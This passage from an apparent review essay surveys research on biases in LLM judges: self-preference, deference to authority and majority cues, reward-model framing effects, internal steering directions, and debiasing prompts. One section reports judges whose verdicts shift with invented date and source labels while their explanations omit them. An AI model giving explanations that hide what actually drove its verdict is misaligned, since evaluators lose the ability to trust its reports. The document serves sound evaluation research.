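| Real quality | good answers, and other competent judges should agree | nothing, because the preference is deserved |
| Guessing on hard questions | any wrong answer the judge can't see through | a more capable judge |

### Recognition, familiarity and style

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) introduced the self-recognition hypothesis in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model which of two summaries was better and, separately, which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%. A model's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them.

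This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model trained to choose its own summary in one two-way question may also choose it when a similar question asks about quality. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that a correlation could not prove causation, and they used "self" in what they called a prosaic sense, without claiming that a model has any notion of itself. They also put false author labels on the summaries. On one of the two sets of articles, both GPT models then preferred the summary labelled as their own. The labels made no clear difference on the other set, or for Llama 2 on either set.

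Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges simply prefer familiar text. They measured familiarity by perplexity,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the judge gives to the $i$-th of the text's $n$ tokens. Predictable text has low perplexity. Judges rated such text more highly than people did, whether or not they had written it. Since a model's own text is usually predictable to it, self-preference would follow without any recognition.

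The idea that judges favour familiar text has held up fairly well as a partial explanation. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four model families, without having any judge assess its own outputs. Judges still gave about 6.7 percentage points more support to answers from their own family. Those answers had a perplexity of about 2 for the judge, compared with about 4 for answers from other families (lower perplexity means more predictable text). Adding this difference to the statistical model shrank the family effect by 61%. The researchers don't conclude that familiarity causes 61% of the bias, because shared ideas about what makes a good answer could make a text both predictable and highly rated.

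*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found a weaker link between preference and perplexity when judges compared answers in different languages. The correlation was only −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for 9–16% of the variation in preference. A judge also leaned towards English over Chinese when the difference in perplexity was the same.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tested the role of style by having another model rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style. They measured bias as the win rate a judge gave its own answers minus the win rate that a panel of two unrelated models gave them. For the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B, the bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points after rewriting. Training two different models on the same data also reduced the bias in both. These results suggest that judges don't favour their own answers only because those answers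 are better. But rewriting also changes how predictable an answer is and hides clues to which model wrote it, so the test can't separate the effects of style, familiarity and recognition. Pretrained versions also showed the bias, so preference training isn't needed to produce it.

### Quality and guessing

A strong model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better. Awuni and colleagues show how much this can distort a measurement of bias. When they compared each judge's support for its own model family with its support for other families, Qwen looked heavily biased (16.0 points) and Yi not at all (−0.4). But Qwen's answers were the best in the set and Yi's were the worst. When the researchers compared different judges on the same family's answers, the Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support and the other judges gave them 54.4%. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%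 support and the other judges gave them 42.1%. Both judges therefore favoured their own family by 7.6 points.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with checkable answers and found that much of stronger models' self-preference was justified because their answers were correct. Harmful self-preference, where a judge votes for its own wrong answer, persisted especially on questions the judge had failed. Judges may be standing by their own mistakes, or they may be guessing because they can't grade a problem they can't solve.

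Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control that separates the two.

1. Take a question on which the judge's own answer is wrong and another model's answer, the reference, is right.
2. Have the judge compare the two in both orders, and record the average probability that it votes for its own answer.
3. Find other models that also answered this question wrongly.
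4. Have the same judge compare their wrong answers with the same reference, and average the probability that it votes for them.
5. Subtract the second probability from the first, and test whether the average difference over all questions is above zero.

For open-ended questions, a panel of unrelated models decides which answer is worse. A judge that only guesses will vote for its own wrong answers as often as for other models' wrong answers, so the difference between the two rates will be about zero.

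| Question | Vote for its own wrong answer | Vote for another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.10 |

The control reduces this judge's harmful self-preference from 60 to 10 percentage points, a fall of 83%. In a real case, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers to 20 math problems 54.1% of the time and for matched wrong answers 34.1% of the time. The difference is 20.0 points, which is 63% lower than the 54.1% measured without the control.

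The researchers applied the control to the set-ups of four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and Chen. Their headline figure is 89.6%. According to the detailed results, this is the average relative fall, calculated like the 63% above, across 50 combinations of judge and dataset. It is therefore not a share of studies or of verdicts. The researchers describe it inconsistently elsewhere, as the share of "total self-preference probability mass" covered by the results that remain significant in the abstract, and as the share of reported instances with no sign of narcissism in the lay summary of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*.

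Some judges voted for other models' wrong answers more often than for their own, which counts as a fall of more than 100% and raises the average. Judges voted for their own wrong answers 38.8% of the time on average and for matched ones 34.0% of the time. A significant preference for their own wrong answers remained in 28 of the 54 combinations. On a general knowledge test, Llama-3.3-70B still favoured its own by 23.3 points.

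The 50 combinations do not include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judging the news summaries from the self-recognition study. In that test, both models voted for their own weaker summaries 18 to 23 points less often than for other models' weaker summaries. The result depends partly on GPT-5's judgments of which summaries were weaker, and Roytburg and colleagues did not repeat the training experiment. But the two models used to develop the self-recognition hypothesis no longer show the bias it was meant to explain.

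The control also overturns the conclusion that small models are the most biased. Chen and colleagues had found a bias of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. On the same dataset, Roytburg and colleagues found that the smallest model voted for its own weaker answers 49.8% of the time and for other models' weaker answers 50.0% of the time. It was choosing roughly at random, which looks like self-preference when a model's answers are usually the worse ones. The 14-billion model had a surplus of 9.2 points and the 32-billion model one of 11.9.

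The self-preference that remains after the control may not be narcissism either. A judge could repeat its original mistake when it checks its own answer, and so find that answer more convincing than the matched one, which is equally wrong. The results were similar when the researchers used only matches with the same wrong final answer, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because two answers can reach the same error by different reasoning. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* had reported that reasoning before the verdict reduces harmful self-preference, but under the control the results were mixed, and several Qwen judges favoured themselves more when they reasoned first.

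### Do current judges still favour themselves?

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one. The researchers compared the rank a judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

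Comparing how different judges rank the same answer controls for its quality, but guessing can still look like bias when a model's answers are weak. A judge that ordered the eight answers at random would rank its own 4.5 on average. The other judges ranked Qwen 3.8 27B's answers at about 7, so if Qwen agreed with them on most questions and guessed on one in eight, it would appear to favour its own answers by about 0.32 places. Guessing can't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers at about 1.7 when the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. This could happen if Sol writes a certain kind of medical answer and also ranks that kind highly. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so nobody yet knows whose ranking is closer to expert opinion.

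Whether a judge appears to favour itself also depends on the measure. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher, because it marked other models' answers down even more. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but most of that was deserved, since the other judges also usually put it first.

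Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* that some judges are biased against their own answers. They took pairs of answers to which two other models had given nearly equal scores, and counted how often each of 20 judges chose its own answer in both orders. They then subtracted a baseline rate, measured on pairs in which neither answer was the judge's. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only 19.3% of the time against 42.2%. Eight judges significantly favoured themselves and nine significantly favoured others. The baseline corrects for judges whose choice changes with the order of the answers, but not for a judge's preference for certain kinds of answer. Each baseline pair is counted with each answer in turn as the target, so any preference between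 the two averages out, and a judge that favours lists and also writes them would still appear to favour itself.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured its own answers on code but not on simple instructions, whereas a trait like narcissism should show up across tasks. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) asked judges whether answers met requirements that a program could check, such as containing no commas. For requirements that an answer had failed, it compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own answers and those of unrelated models. On code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.78 times as likely to wrongly pass its own answers as those of unrelated models. On simple instructions, the ratio was 0.98.

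These results also show that objective criteria don't prevent the bias. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. The effect of self-preference is probably smaller than that, because the ratio pools failures on different tests, and a strong model fails mostly the hard ones, where failures are also harder to spot. Still, Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty.

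### What happens when a judge is told which answer is its own?

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) separated the effect of a stated author from that of the text. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from 200 prewritten sentences, and repeated this 30 times. The selections had no style of their own, because the models wrote none of the words, but they differed enough in content for a simple classifier to name the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

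The models then scored the unlabelled selections from 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than others, but nearly every other judge rated them highly too. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. They take this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a judge's own choices should be the most familiar to it. But this is a weak test, because prewritten sentences in random order are hardly more predictable to the judge that picked them.

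For the second part, the researchers paired the judge's own selections with other models' selections that it had scored about equally. They showed the judge each selection twice, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model".

| Who really made the selection | Score when labelled as the judge's own | Score when labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
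| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed scores by 0.43 points, while the real author made no difference. All ten judges scored selections higher when they were labelled "own" than when they were labelled "other". Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges raised the scores of "own" selections and lowered those of "other" selections. GPT-5.5 lowered the scores of "other" selections but didn't raise those of "own" selections.

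This is the closest any of these experiments comes to narcissism, since a claim about authorship changed the score of identical content. But when Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised novelty scores by 0.24 points on a ten-point scale and lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. The judges may have learned from human writing how people talk about their own ideas and those of others, but no one has tested this.

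Ansari and colleagues got a seemingly opposite result when they put model names on the medical answers. Self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The results probably differ because a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" identifies the judge's own answer only if the judge knows which model it is, and the name also carries that model's reputation. The phrase "Your own selection" identifies the answer as the judge's own without carrying a reputation.

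### Which fixes follow?

Hiding authorship removes little more than the effect of labels. An evaluator should still remove model names and phrases such as "your previous answer", which matter most when a model reviews and revises its own work. But judges in the medical study favoured their own answers even without names, so anonymising answers does not guarantee a fair verdict.

When style or familiarity causes the bias, a third model can paraphrase all the answers before the judge sees them, but it may also correct mistakes or add new ones. Using judges from other model families leaves the answers unchanged. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* suggests reserving one family for judging and keeping it out of the comparison, but notes that overlapping training data may preserve some of the bias. The usual compromise is a mixed panel. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of judges from five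 families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. The panel also needs to be balanced, because Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of pairwise results changed when one judge on the panel shared a family with one of the candidates.

None of this helps much when a judge is guessing. In that case, the evaluator needs a judge that can solve the problem or a reference solution in the prompt. Adding a reference solution sharply reduced the number of wrong math answers GPT-4 accepted in 2023. If a judge prefers its own answers because they are better, only the measurement needs fixing. Comparing several judges on the same answer accounts for quality, and the matched control of Roytburg and colleagues also accounts for guessing. An evaluator should run these checks before choosing a remedy, because a drop in votes for the judge's own answers could also mean that the judge now undervalues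 good work.

The idea of narcissism prompted researchers to ask whether judges recognise their own text and whether labels sway them, and they found that labels do. But the idea mostly hindered efforts to measure the bias, because it directed attention to how often judges voted for their own wrong answers. For years, few researchers checked how often the same judges voted for other models' wrong answers.

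## Do authority, majority and framing cues sway judges as they sway people?

The human analogy explains how LLM judges respond to social cues better than it explains their self-preference. Psychologists have long studied how people respond to experts, majorities and the wording of a question, and their theories make specific predictions that researchers can test on models. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people comparing the lengths of lines often went along with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard later distinguished two reasons people conform: informational influence, in which they treat others' answers as evidence about what is true, and normative influence, in which they want to be accepted or to avoid conflict.

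### Predictions that came true

In an early study, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Guiming Chen and colleagues added fake references and rich formatting to answers, then gave the same material to human and LLM judges. They found that both were vulnerable to varying degrees. Ye and colleagues cite the study as one of their sources for authority bias.

Research on persuasion predicts that advice from experts will count for more than the same advice from anyone else. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) tested this on four models with 900 yes-or-no questions. Each prompt included a sentence claiming that a group of friends, experts or other LLMs had all given the same answer. For each source, that answer was right half the time. The table shows how often the models followed a wrong answer attributed to a group of nine.

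| Type of question | Nine experts | Nine other LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Ethics | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Nine friends influenced the models about as much as nine LLMs did, and larger groups had more influence than smaller ones. In a second experiment, one person and one LLM gave opposite answers. The models changed their original answer in only 4% to 13% of cases. In those cases, they moved to the person's answer 81% to 95% of the time if the person was an expert, but moved to the LLM's answer more often if the person was a friend.

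Group size and expertise therefore sway the models in the same direction that psychologists found in people. Bajaj and Tiganj suggest that models have learned to treat an expert's answer as strong evidence, or to follow hints about whom to defer to. They don't think the models were conforming for social reasons, because a model answering a quiz question has nobody's approval to gain.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto et al., 2026) tested more directly whether models conform for social reasons. It used a question with no right answer, such as whether a group should display apples or bananas in a room. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit, told it that other members preferred the other, and asked for its vote. If the model used the others' opinions only as evidence, it shouldn't matter whether the ballot was public. Four of the six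 models voted with the others more often when the ballot was public. Five of the six did so more often when the prompt added that the vote would affect a later evaluation. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the public ballot but strongly to the evaluation.

Publicity and evaluation also strengthen normative conformity in people, so the psychological theory succeeds here. The result is weaker evidence that models have a social motive, because the prompt describes a meeting with a named participant, and a model could answer by working out what a person in that position would probably do. Pilli and Nallur's models similarly reproduced human biases when asked to predict people's choices. Bito and colleagues also report early signs that normative and informational conformity have different internal representations in one model. However, they compared the effect of adding a sentence about public voting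 with that of adding one about the others' knowledge of the room, and two sentences with different meanings should affect a model's internals differently anyway.

Psychology has been most useful here as a source of hypotheses. Someone who knew only how transformers work would have had little reason to compare a public ballot with an anonymous one, or nine experts with nine friends. These comparisons are worth making even if the cause turns out to be different in models, provided that researchers who find a human-like result go on to investigate its cause.

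### "Framing" and "mere exposure" in reward models

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), the source of the "Love" and "Freedom" results, borrows two more terms from psychology. Ten reward models scored every possible one-token answer to questions about the greatest, best and worst thing ever. The researchers compared these scores with word lists in which experts had rated how positive or negative each word is.

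The scores separated positive words from one another more sharply than negative words when the question asked for the greatest or best thing, but on average this pattern reversed when it asked for the worst thing. Christian and colleagues compare this to a framing effect in people. People choosing between an exciting but expensive holiday far away and an unremarkable one near home tend to pick the exciting one when asked which they prefer, because they look for attractions. They also tend to pick it when asked which they would cancel, because they then look for drawbacks.

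The reversal held on average but not in every model. Nine of the ten reward models were more sensitive to positive words when asked for the best thing, but only five were more sensitive to negative words when asked for the worst.

The comparison with framing is also loose. The two questions about holidays present the same decision in different words, so a consistent person would give matching answers. "What is the worst thing ever?" is a different question from "What is the best thing ever?", and negative words are good answers to it, so a reward model should score them higher. This doesn't explain why the scores separate suitable answers more finely than unsuitable ones. One possible reason is that "love" and "happiness" are both strong candidates for the best thing ever, while "murder" and "headache" are both plainly wrong, and training does little to make a reward model rank wrong answers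 precisely.

The researchers suggest that the instructions given to raters may contribute. Developers ask raters which of two answers is better, not which is worse, and this may make reward models less sensitive at the harmful end of the scale, where sensitivity matters for safety training. With only two answers, the two questions are logically equivalent. But if raters behave like the holidaymakers, they will sometimes pick the same answer both times, and the two instructions will produce different labels. A developer could test this by having raters label the same pairs under each instruction and training a reward model on each set of labels. If the two models differed, they would have inherited a human framing bias through the raters' labels.

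"Mere exposure" is the tendency of people to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. All ten reward models scored common English words higher than rare ones for "best", eight did for "greatest" and seven did for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which could account for some of this. When Christian and colleagues adjusted for how positive the words were, they found a significant effect of frequency in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". Much of the apparent effect for "best" therefore seems to have come from the words' positive meaning.

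For the rest, the researchers suspect leakage from the underlying language model, which the group later showed is also how reward models acquire their preference for "Love" or "Freedom". Pretraining explicitly teaches a model to give common words a high probability, whereas people grow fond of what they see often without such training. If leakage is responsible, a word's reward should follow the probability that the base model gives it as an answer to that particular question, rather than how common the word is in general, as exposure alone would predict.

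### What happens inside the judge

Most of this evidence compares a model's inputs and outputs. Xu and colleagues also examined the steps in between. They took answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks, added a favorable or unfavorable version of each of seven cues, and had seven judges score the results from 1 to 10. The table shows the average score changes for Llama-3.1-8B, which gave the unaltered answers an average of 5.84.

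| Cue | Favorable version | Change | Unfavorable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 96% of reviewers rated it highly | −0.46 | only 19% did | −1.56 |
| Author's identity | an LGBTQ+ advocate | −0.19 | a known extremist | −0.94 |
| References | an invented citation | +0.02 | "citation needed" and a note that no source supports the claims | −0.79 |
| Length | slightly padded | +0.16 | shortened | −0.60 |
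| Revision | professionally refined | +0.77 | raw AI output | −0.57 |
| Source | "GPT-4" | +0.01 | "GPT-2" | −0.38 |
| Tone | scholarly | +0.17 | exasperated | −0.07 |

All seven judges lowered their scores for unfavorable cues more than they raised them for favorable ones. The average penalty ranged from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. The researchers compare this asymmetry to negativity bias, people's tendency to give bad information more weight than good.

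The majority result doesn't fit the bandwagon effect well, though. A judge that followed the crowd should have raised its score when told that 96% of reviewers liked the answer, but Llama lowered it. The notes were inside the markers for the start and end of the answer, so the judge may have treated the praise as part of the answer. Marking down an answer for boasting about its reviews would be reasonable. This can't be the whole explanation, because the boast about professional revision raised the score more than any other cue did. These judges are also no longer current, and Lukassen and colleagues found no clear bandwagon bias in newer ones.

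To see what the cues did inside three of the judges, the researchers recorded the model's internal state at each layer, a list of several thousand numbers, just before it gave its score. They did this with and without the cue and subtracted one state from the other. The differences for any one cue lay mostly along three to five directions, and each cue had its own main direction. If $h$ is the internal state at some layer, $v$ the direction for a cue and $\alpha$ a chosen strength, they could then imitate the cue by replacing the state with

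$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

and letting the remaining layers run as usual. With a negative $\alpha$, they could try to cancel a cue that was really there.

When answers had no note, adding the direction for an unfavorable majority shifted Llama's distribution of scores by 3.43 points. A random direction of the same strength shifted it by 0.31. The directions for other cues shifted it by 1.38 on average, so the cues share only part of a mechanism. When the note was present, subtracting the direction removed 61% of the note's effect on the distribution, or 51% on answers that the researchers had not used to find the direction.

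The directions also helped predict which answers would lose at least a point because of a cue. On three benchmarks held out of training, a simple predictor based on the directions reached an AUC of 0.82, while an LLM that read only the text reached about 0.63. AUC here is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen answer that loses points this way as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that doesn't, and guessing gives 0.5. An evaluator with access to a judge's internal states could use such a predictor to choose which verdicts to recheck.

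These experiments locate part of the mechanism, but they don't show whether it resembles a human one. Suppose one judge lowers its score because it treats the reviewers' opinion as evidence, another because raters marked down answers with such notes, and a third because the word "reviewers" rarely appears in good answers. All three could have an internal direction that lowers scores when added and restores them when subtracted. Researchers have found similar directions for many other things models represent, including truthfulness and refusing harmful requests.

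The steering results show that moving the internal state along a direction is enough to change the score, and Xu and colleagues claim no more than that. Without steering, the judge might reach the same score in a different way. The link between the directions and low scores is also partly built in, because the researchers derived the directions for unfavorable cues from examples in which the score had fallen by at least two points. To support the human analogy, they would have to test for an effect that only a human-like process would produce. For example, if the majority direction reflected normative influence, it should have less effect when the judge's verdict is anonymous.

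### Is following the majority an error?

A teacher who learns that most colleagues failed an essay has a reason to read it again. Xu and colleagues considered whether their judges were also using evidence sensibly. Three graduate students compared answers with and without the notes and rated them equal in quality, with averages within 0.04 points of "equivalent" on a five-point scale. The researchers concluded that the judges were overreacting. But the students saw both versions and could tell that only the note differed, while the judges saw one version at a time. People who saw only the version with the note might have marked it down too.

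Bayes' rule shows when a note should change a verdict. Suppose that a judge has read an answer to a maths problem and considers it 70% likely to be correct, which is odds of 7 to 3. The prompt also contains a note that most reviewers marked the answer wrong. If 80% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones receive such a note, the odds that the answer is correct become

$$\frac{7}{3}\times\frac{0.2}{0.8}=\frac{7}{12},$$

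or about 37%. The judge should change its verdict from "correct" to "wrong". If a tester attached the note without looking at the answer, wrong and correct answers are equally likely to carry it. The fraction is then 1, and the judge should stay at 70%.

The judge can't tell from the note which situation it is in. Let $g$ be the probability that the note is genuine, and suppose that a fake note is unfavorable half the time whatever the answer. The odds are then

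$$\frac{7}{3}\times\frac{0.2g+0.5(1-g)}{0.8g+0.5(1-g)},$$

which fall below 1 when $g$ is greater than two thirds. If the judge's own reading had left it only 60% confident, the note would need to be just over one third likely to be genuine. A judge that uses notes sensibly will therefore follow them more often on questions it finds hard, which is also what psychologists report about people under uncertainty. Finding this pattern in a judge doesn't show that it has stopped thinking and started copying.

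Whether a change of verdict is a bias depends on the evaluator's instructions. If the evaluator tells the judge to assess only the text and ignore any notes, every change is an error. If the evaluator explains that the ratings come from qualified reviewers and should count, a judge that never changes its verdict is wrong. *Inside the Unfair Judge* tells its readers that the notes are irrelevant, but its prompts ask the judge to be strict or fair without mentioning the notes.

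An evaluator could learn more by running the same test with all three kinds of prompt. If a judge uses the notes as evidence, its score should change a lot when it is told they are reliable and hardly at all when it is told to ignore them, though such instructions don't always work. If it reacts only to the notes' wording, its score should change by about the same amount under all three prompts.

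Treating the majority's opinion as evidence can't explain everything Llama did, either. If an unfavorable majority makes an answer less likely to be good, a favorable one should normally make it more likely to be good, but Llama lowered its score in both cases. The two results would be consistent only if any note about a majority counted against an answer, and nobody has shown that Llama's scores work that way.

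*Inside the Unfair Judge* gave the judges no information about how reliable the reviewers were. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave its models this information, so the correct response could be calculated. Nine models played a doctor, a lawyer or an investment analyst. The prompt gave each model one piece of evidence of its own and the verdicts of one to three advisers, and stated how accurate the evidence and the advisers were. The paper estimates how much weight the models gave each source. A weight of 1 matches Bayes' rule, and a lower weight means the model underweighted the information. The last column shows how accurate the advisers would have to be for the models' weight on them to be correct.

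| Task | Stated accuracy | Weight on own evidence | Weight on advisers | Accuracy implied for advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 65% |
| Medicine | 67% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Law | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 58% |

In two of the three tasks, the models gave too little weight to other people's verdicts. They gave too much only in the legal task, where all the information was weak. The researchers interpret this as a shift under uncertainty towards something like normative conformity, as in people. A weight of 1.55 means treating advisers who are right 55% of the time as if they were right 58% of the time, which is a small overestimate. The models may be imprecise with numbers and treat all advisers as moderately reliable, but that wouldn't explain why they gave less weight to their own evidence, which was just as accurate. Only the legal task used 55%, so we can't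 tell whether the cause was uncertainty or something about the legal story.

The prompt stated that people and AIs were equally accurate, and the models gave human and AI advisers almost exactly the same weight. Bajaj and Tiganj found a large advantage for human experts over other LLMs, but their prompts did not specify how reliable each source was. We would expect this difference if models use the label "expert" mainly as a clue to accuracy.

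An evaluator who wants an independent opinion should keep reviewers' ratings out of the prompt, even if the judge uses such notes perfectly. Suppose the ratings lead the judge to lower its estimate from 70% to 37%. If the evaluator then combines that estimate with the same ratings, they count twice and the estimate falls to 13%.

### What a judge's explanation leaves out

If a judge explained that it had marked an answer down because of the reviewers, the evaluator could decide whether that was acceptable. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) checked whether judges disclose such influences. They gave six judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, they added invented labels, such as a date of 2025 for one text and 1950 for the other. They then swapped the labels. The shift is the difference in how often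 the judge chose the first text under the two labelings. A positive shift means that the judge favored the text with the newer date.

| Judge | Factual answers: shift (points) | Explanations that mention the date | Stories: shift (points) | Explanations that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
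| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on the stories and never mentioned the date. Source labels also affected verdicts. Judges favored human writers over LLMs, and GPT-4o favored experts even more, again with almost no mention of the label. In *The Silent Judge*, Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani report the same pattern for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two papers share a method and most of their authors, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

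Some of these shifts may be reasonable. A scientific explanation dated 1950 is more likely to be out of date, so a judge that can't find an error in either answer could sensibly prefer the newer one. That argument is much weaker for stories, yet the average shift over all the labels was larger for them, at about 23 points compared with 18 for factual answers. A judge has less evidence of its own about which of two stories is better, so a relevant label should count for more, but it is hard to see how a date of 1950 is relevant to a story's quality.

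The judge's failure to mention the cues in its explanations is harder to defend. People do something similar. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't report what influenced their judgments and offer plausible reasons instead. In this experiment, though, the format of the reply provides a simpler explanation. The prompt asked for the chosen answer first and the reason second, so the reason could not have affected the choice. Asking for the reasons first would change that, but it may not make them complete. Marioriyad and colleagues cite earlier research in which models followed hints in the prompt but left them out of the reasoning they wrote before answering.

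When a judge mentions a label, that doesn't show that the label affected its verdict, either. When the labels described the writers of factual answers as Black or white, Qwen3 mentioned this in 46% of its explanations and Gemma 3 in 25%. Swapping the labels shifted Qwen3's verdicts by only 3 points and Gemma 3's by 0. Gender labels also had little effect on any judge, and no judge mentioned them. The prediction from human prejudice failed for these explicit labels, though not for the prejudice against dialect that Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe.

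An evaluator therefore can't tell from the judge's explanation whether a cue influenced a verdict. The reliable test is to remove the label or swap it with the other answer's label, rerun the judge, and check whether verdicts change more often than when the same prompt is repeated.

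## Do debiasing techniques made for people work on LLM judges?

An evaluator who can't rely on a judge's explanations can still try to prevent errors by warning the judge about a cue that might bias it or asking it to check its verdict. Psychologists have tried both on people for decades. If LLM judges rely on heuristics as people do, the techniques that help judges should be the same ones that help people.

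### What works on people

Warning people about a bias does little to reduce it. In a 1982 review of attempts to debias people, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that neither warnings nor appeals to try harder had much effect on hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found that anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, also persists despite warnings.

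Asking people to consider the opposite is more effective. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with conflicting results. People normally find the study that supports their side more convincing, and asking them to be as objective as possible didn't change this. The bias disappeared when the researchers told them to ask themselves whether they would have rated each study the same if it had found the opposite.

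Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, describes a related experiment by Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig. People answered a factual question, considered how their answer might be wrong, and then answered again. By Hills's account, combining the two answers helped about ten times as much as answering twice without that step.

Changing the task is often the most effective debiasing technique, because people then have no bias to resist. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and that a test detects 80% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Most people greatly overestimate the chance that someone who tests positive is ill. Far more get it right when told that 10 out of 1,000 people are ill, and that 8 of them test positive along with 99 of the 990 healthy people. They can then see that the answer is 8 out of 107.

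### Warning a judge and asking it to check itself

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tried a warning and a self-check on three judges: Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B. The warning (bias-aware prompting) goes in the judge's instructions, names a bias and tells the judge not to be swayed by it. In the self-check (self-critique), the judge gives a verdict, reads it back and reasons about whether a particular bias influenced it, then decides again with this analysis in the prompt.

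The researchers tested seven biases with 500 examples each. They took four sets of examples from earlier work and built three new ones, for authority, confidence and formatting. For the new sets, a model made wrong answers more attractive and correct answers less so. One example is about what happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%. The correct answer is that nothing in particular happens, while the wrong one cites an invented 2021 paper as evidence that phones die.

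The figures in the table are averages over the three judges. They are percentages of correct verdicts, except for position, where they are percentages of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers changed places.

| Bias | Standard prompt | With a warning | With self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 67.0 | 82.7 | 77.5 |
| Verbosity | 88.5 | 88.3 | 95.3 |
| Bandwagon | 91.3 | 93.9 | 95.5 |
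| Sentiment | 83.8 | 86.0 | 87.2 |
| Confidence | 94.7 | 97.1 | 97.3 |
| Formatting | 94.7 | 94.1 | 97.1 |
| Position | 83.7 | 85.3 | 85.9 |

Self-critique raised the score in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, all except gpt-oss-120b on position. Warnings were less reliable. They lowered the score in 7 of the 21, though usually by less than a point, and made a large difference only for authority. On that bias, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.788 to 0.906 with a warning and to 0.844 with self-critique, while Gemma rose from 51% of pairs correct, about chance, to 75% with a warning.

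For six of the seven biases, making the judge reconsider works better than the warning, as the human research would suggest. The exception is authority bias, where the warning works much better.

The researchers also tried an 8-billion-parameter critic model that another group had trained to detect four of the seven biases. It lowered accuracy in five of the nine combinations that involved the new biases. It also made all three judges less consistent when the answers changed places, although it had been trained to detect position bias. Gemma's consistency fell from 84% to 60%.

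### Why self-critique left errors in place

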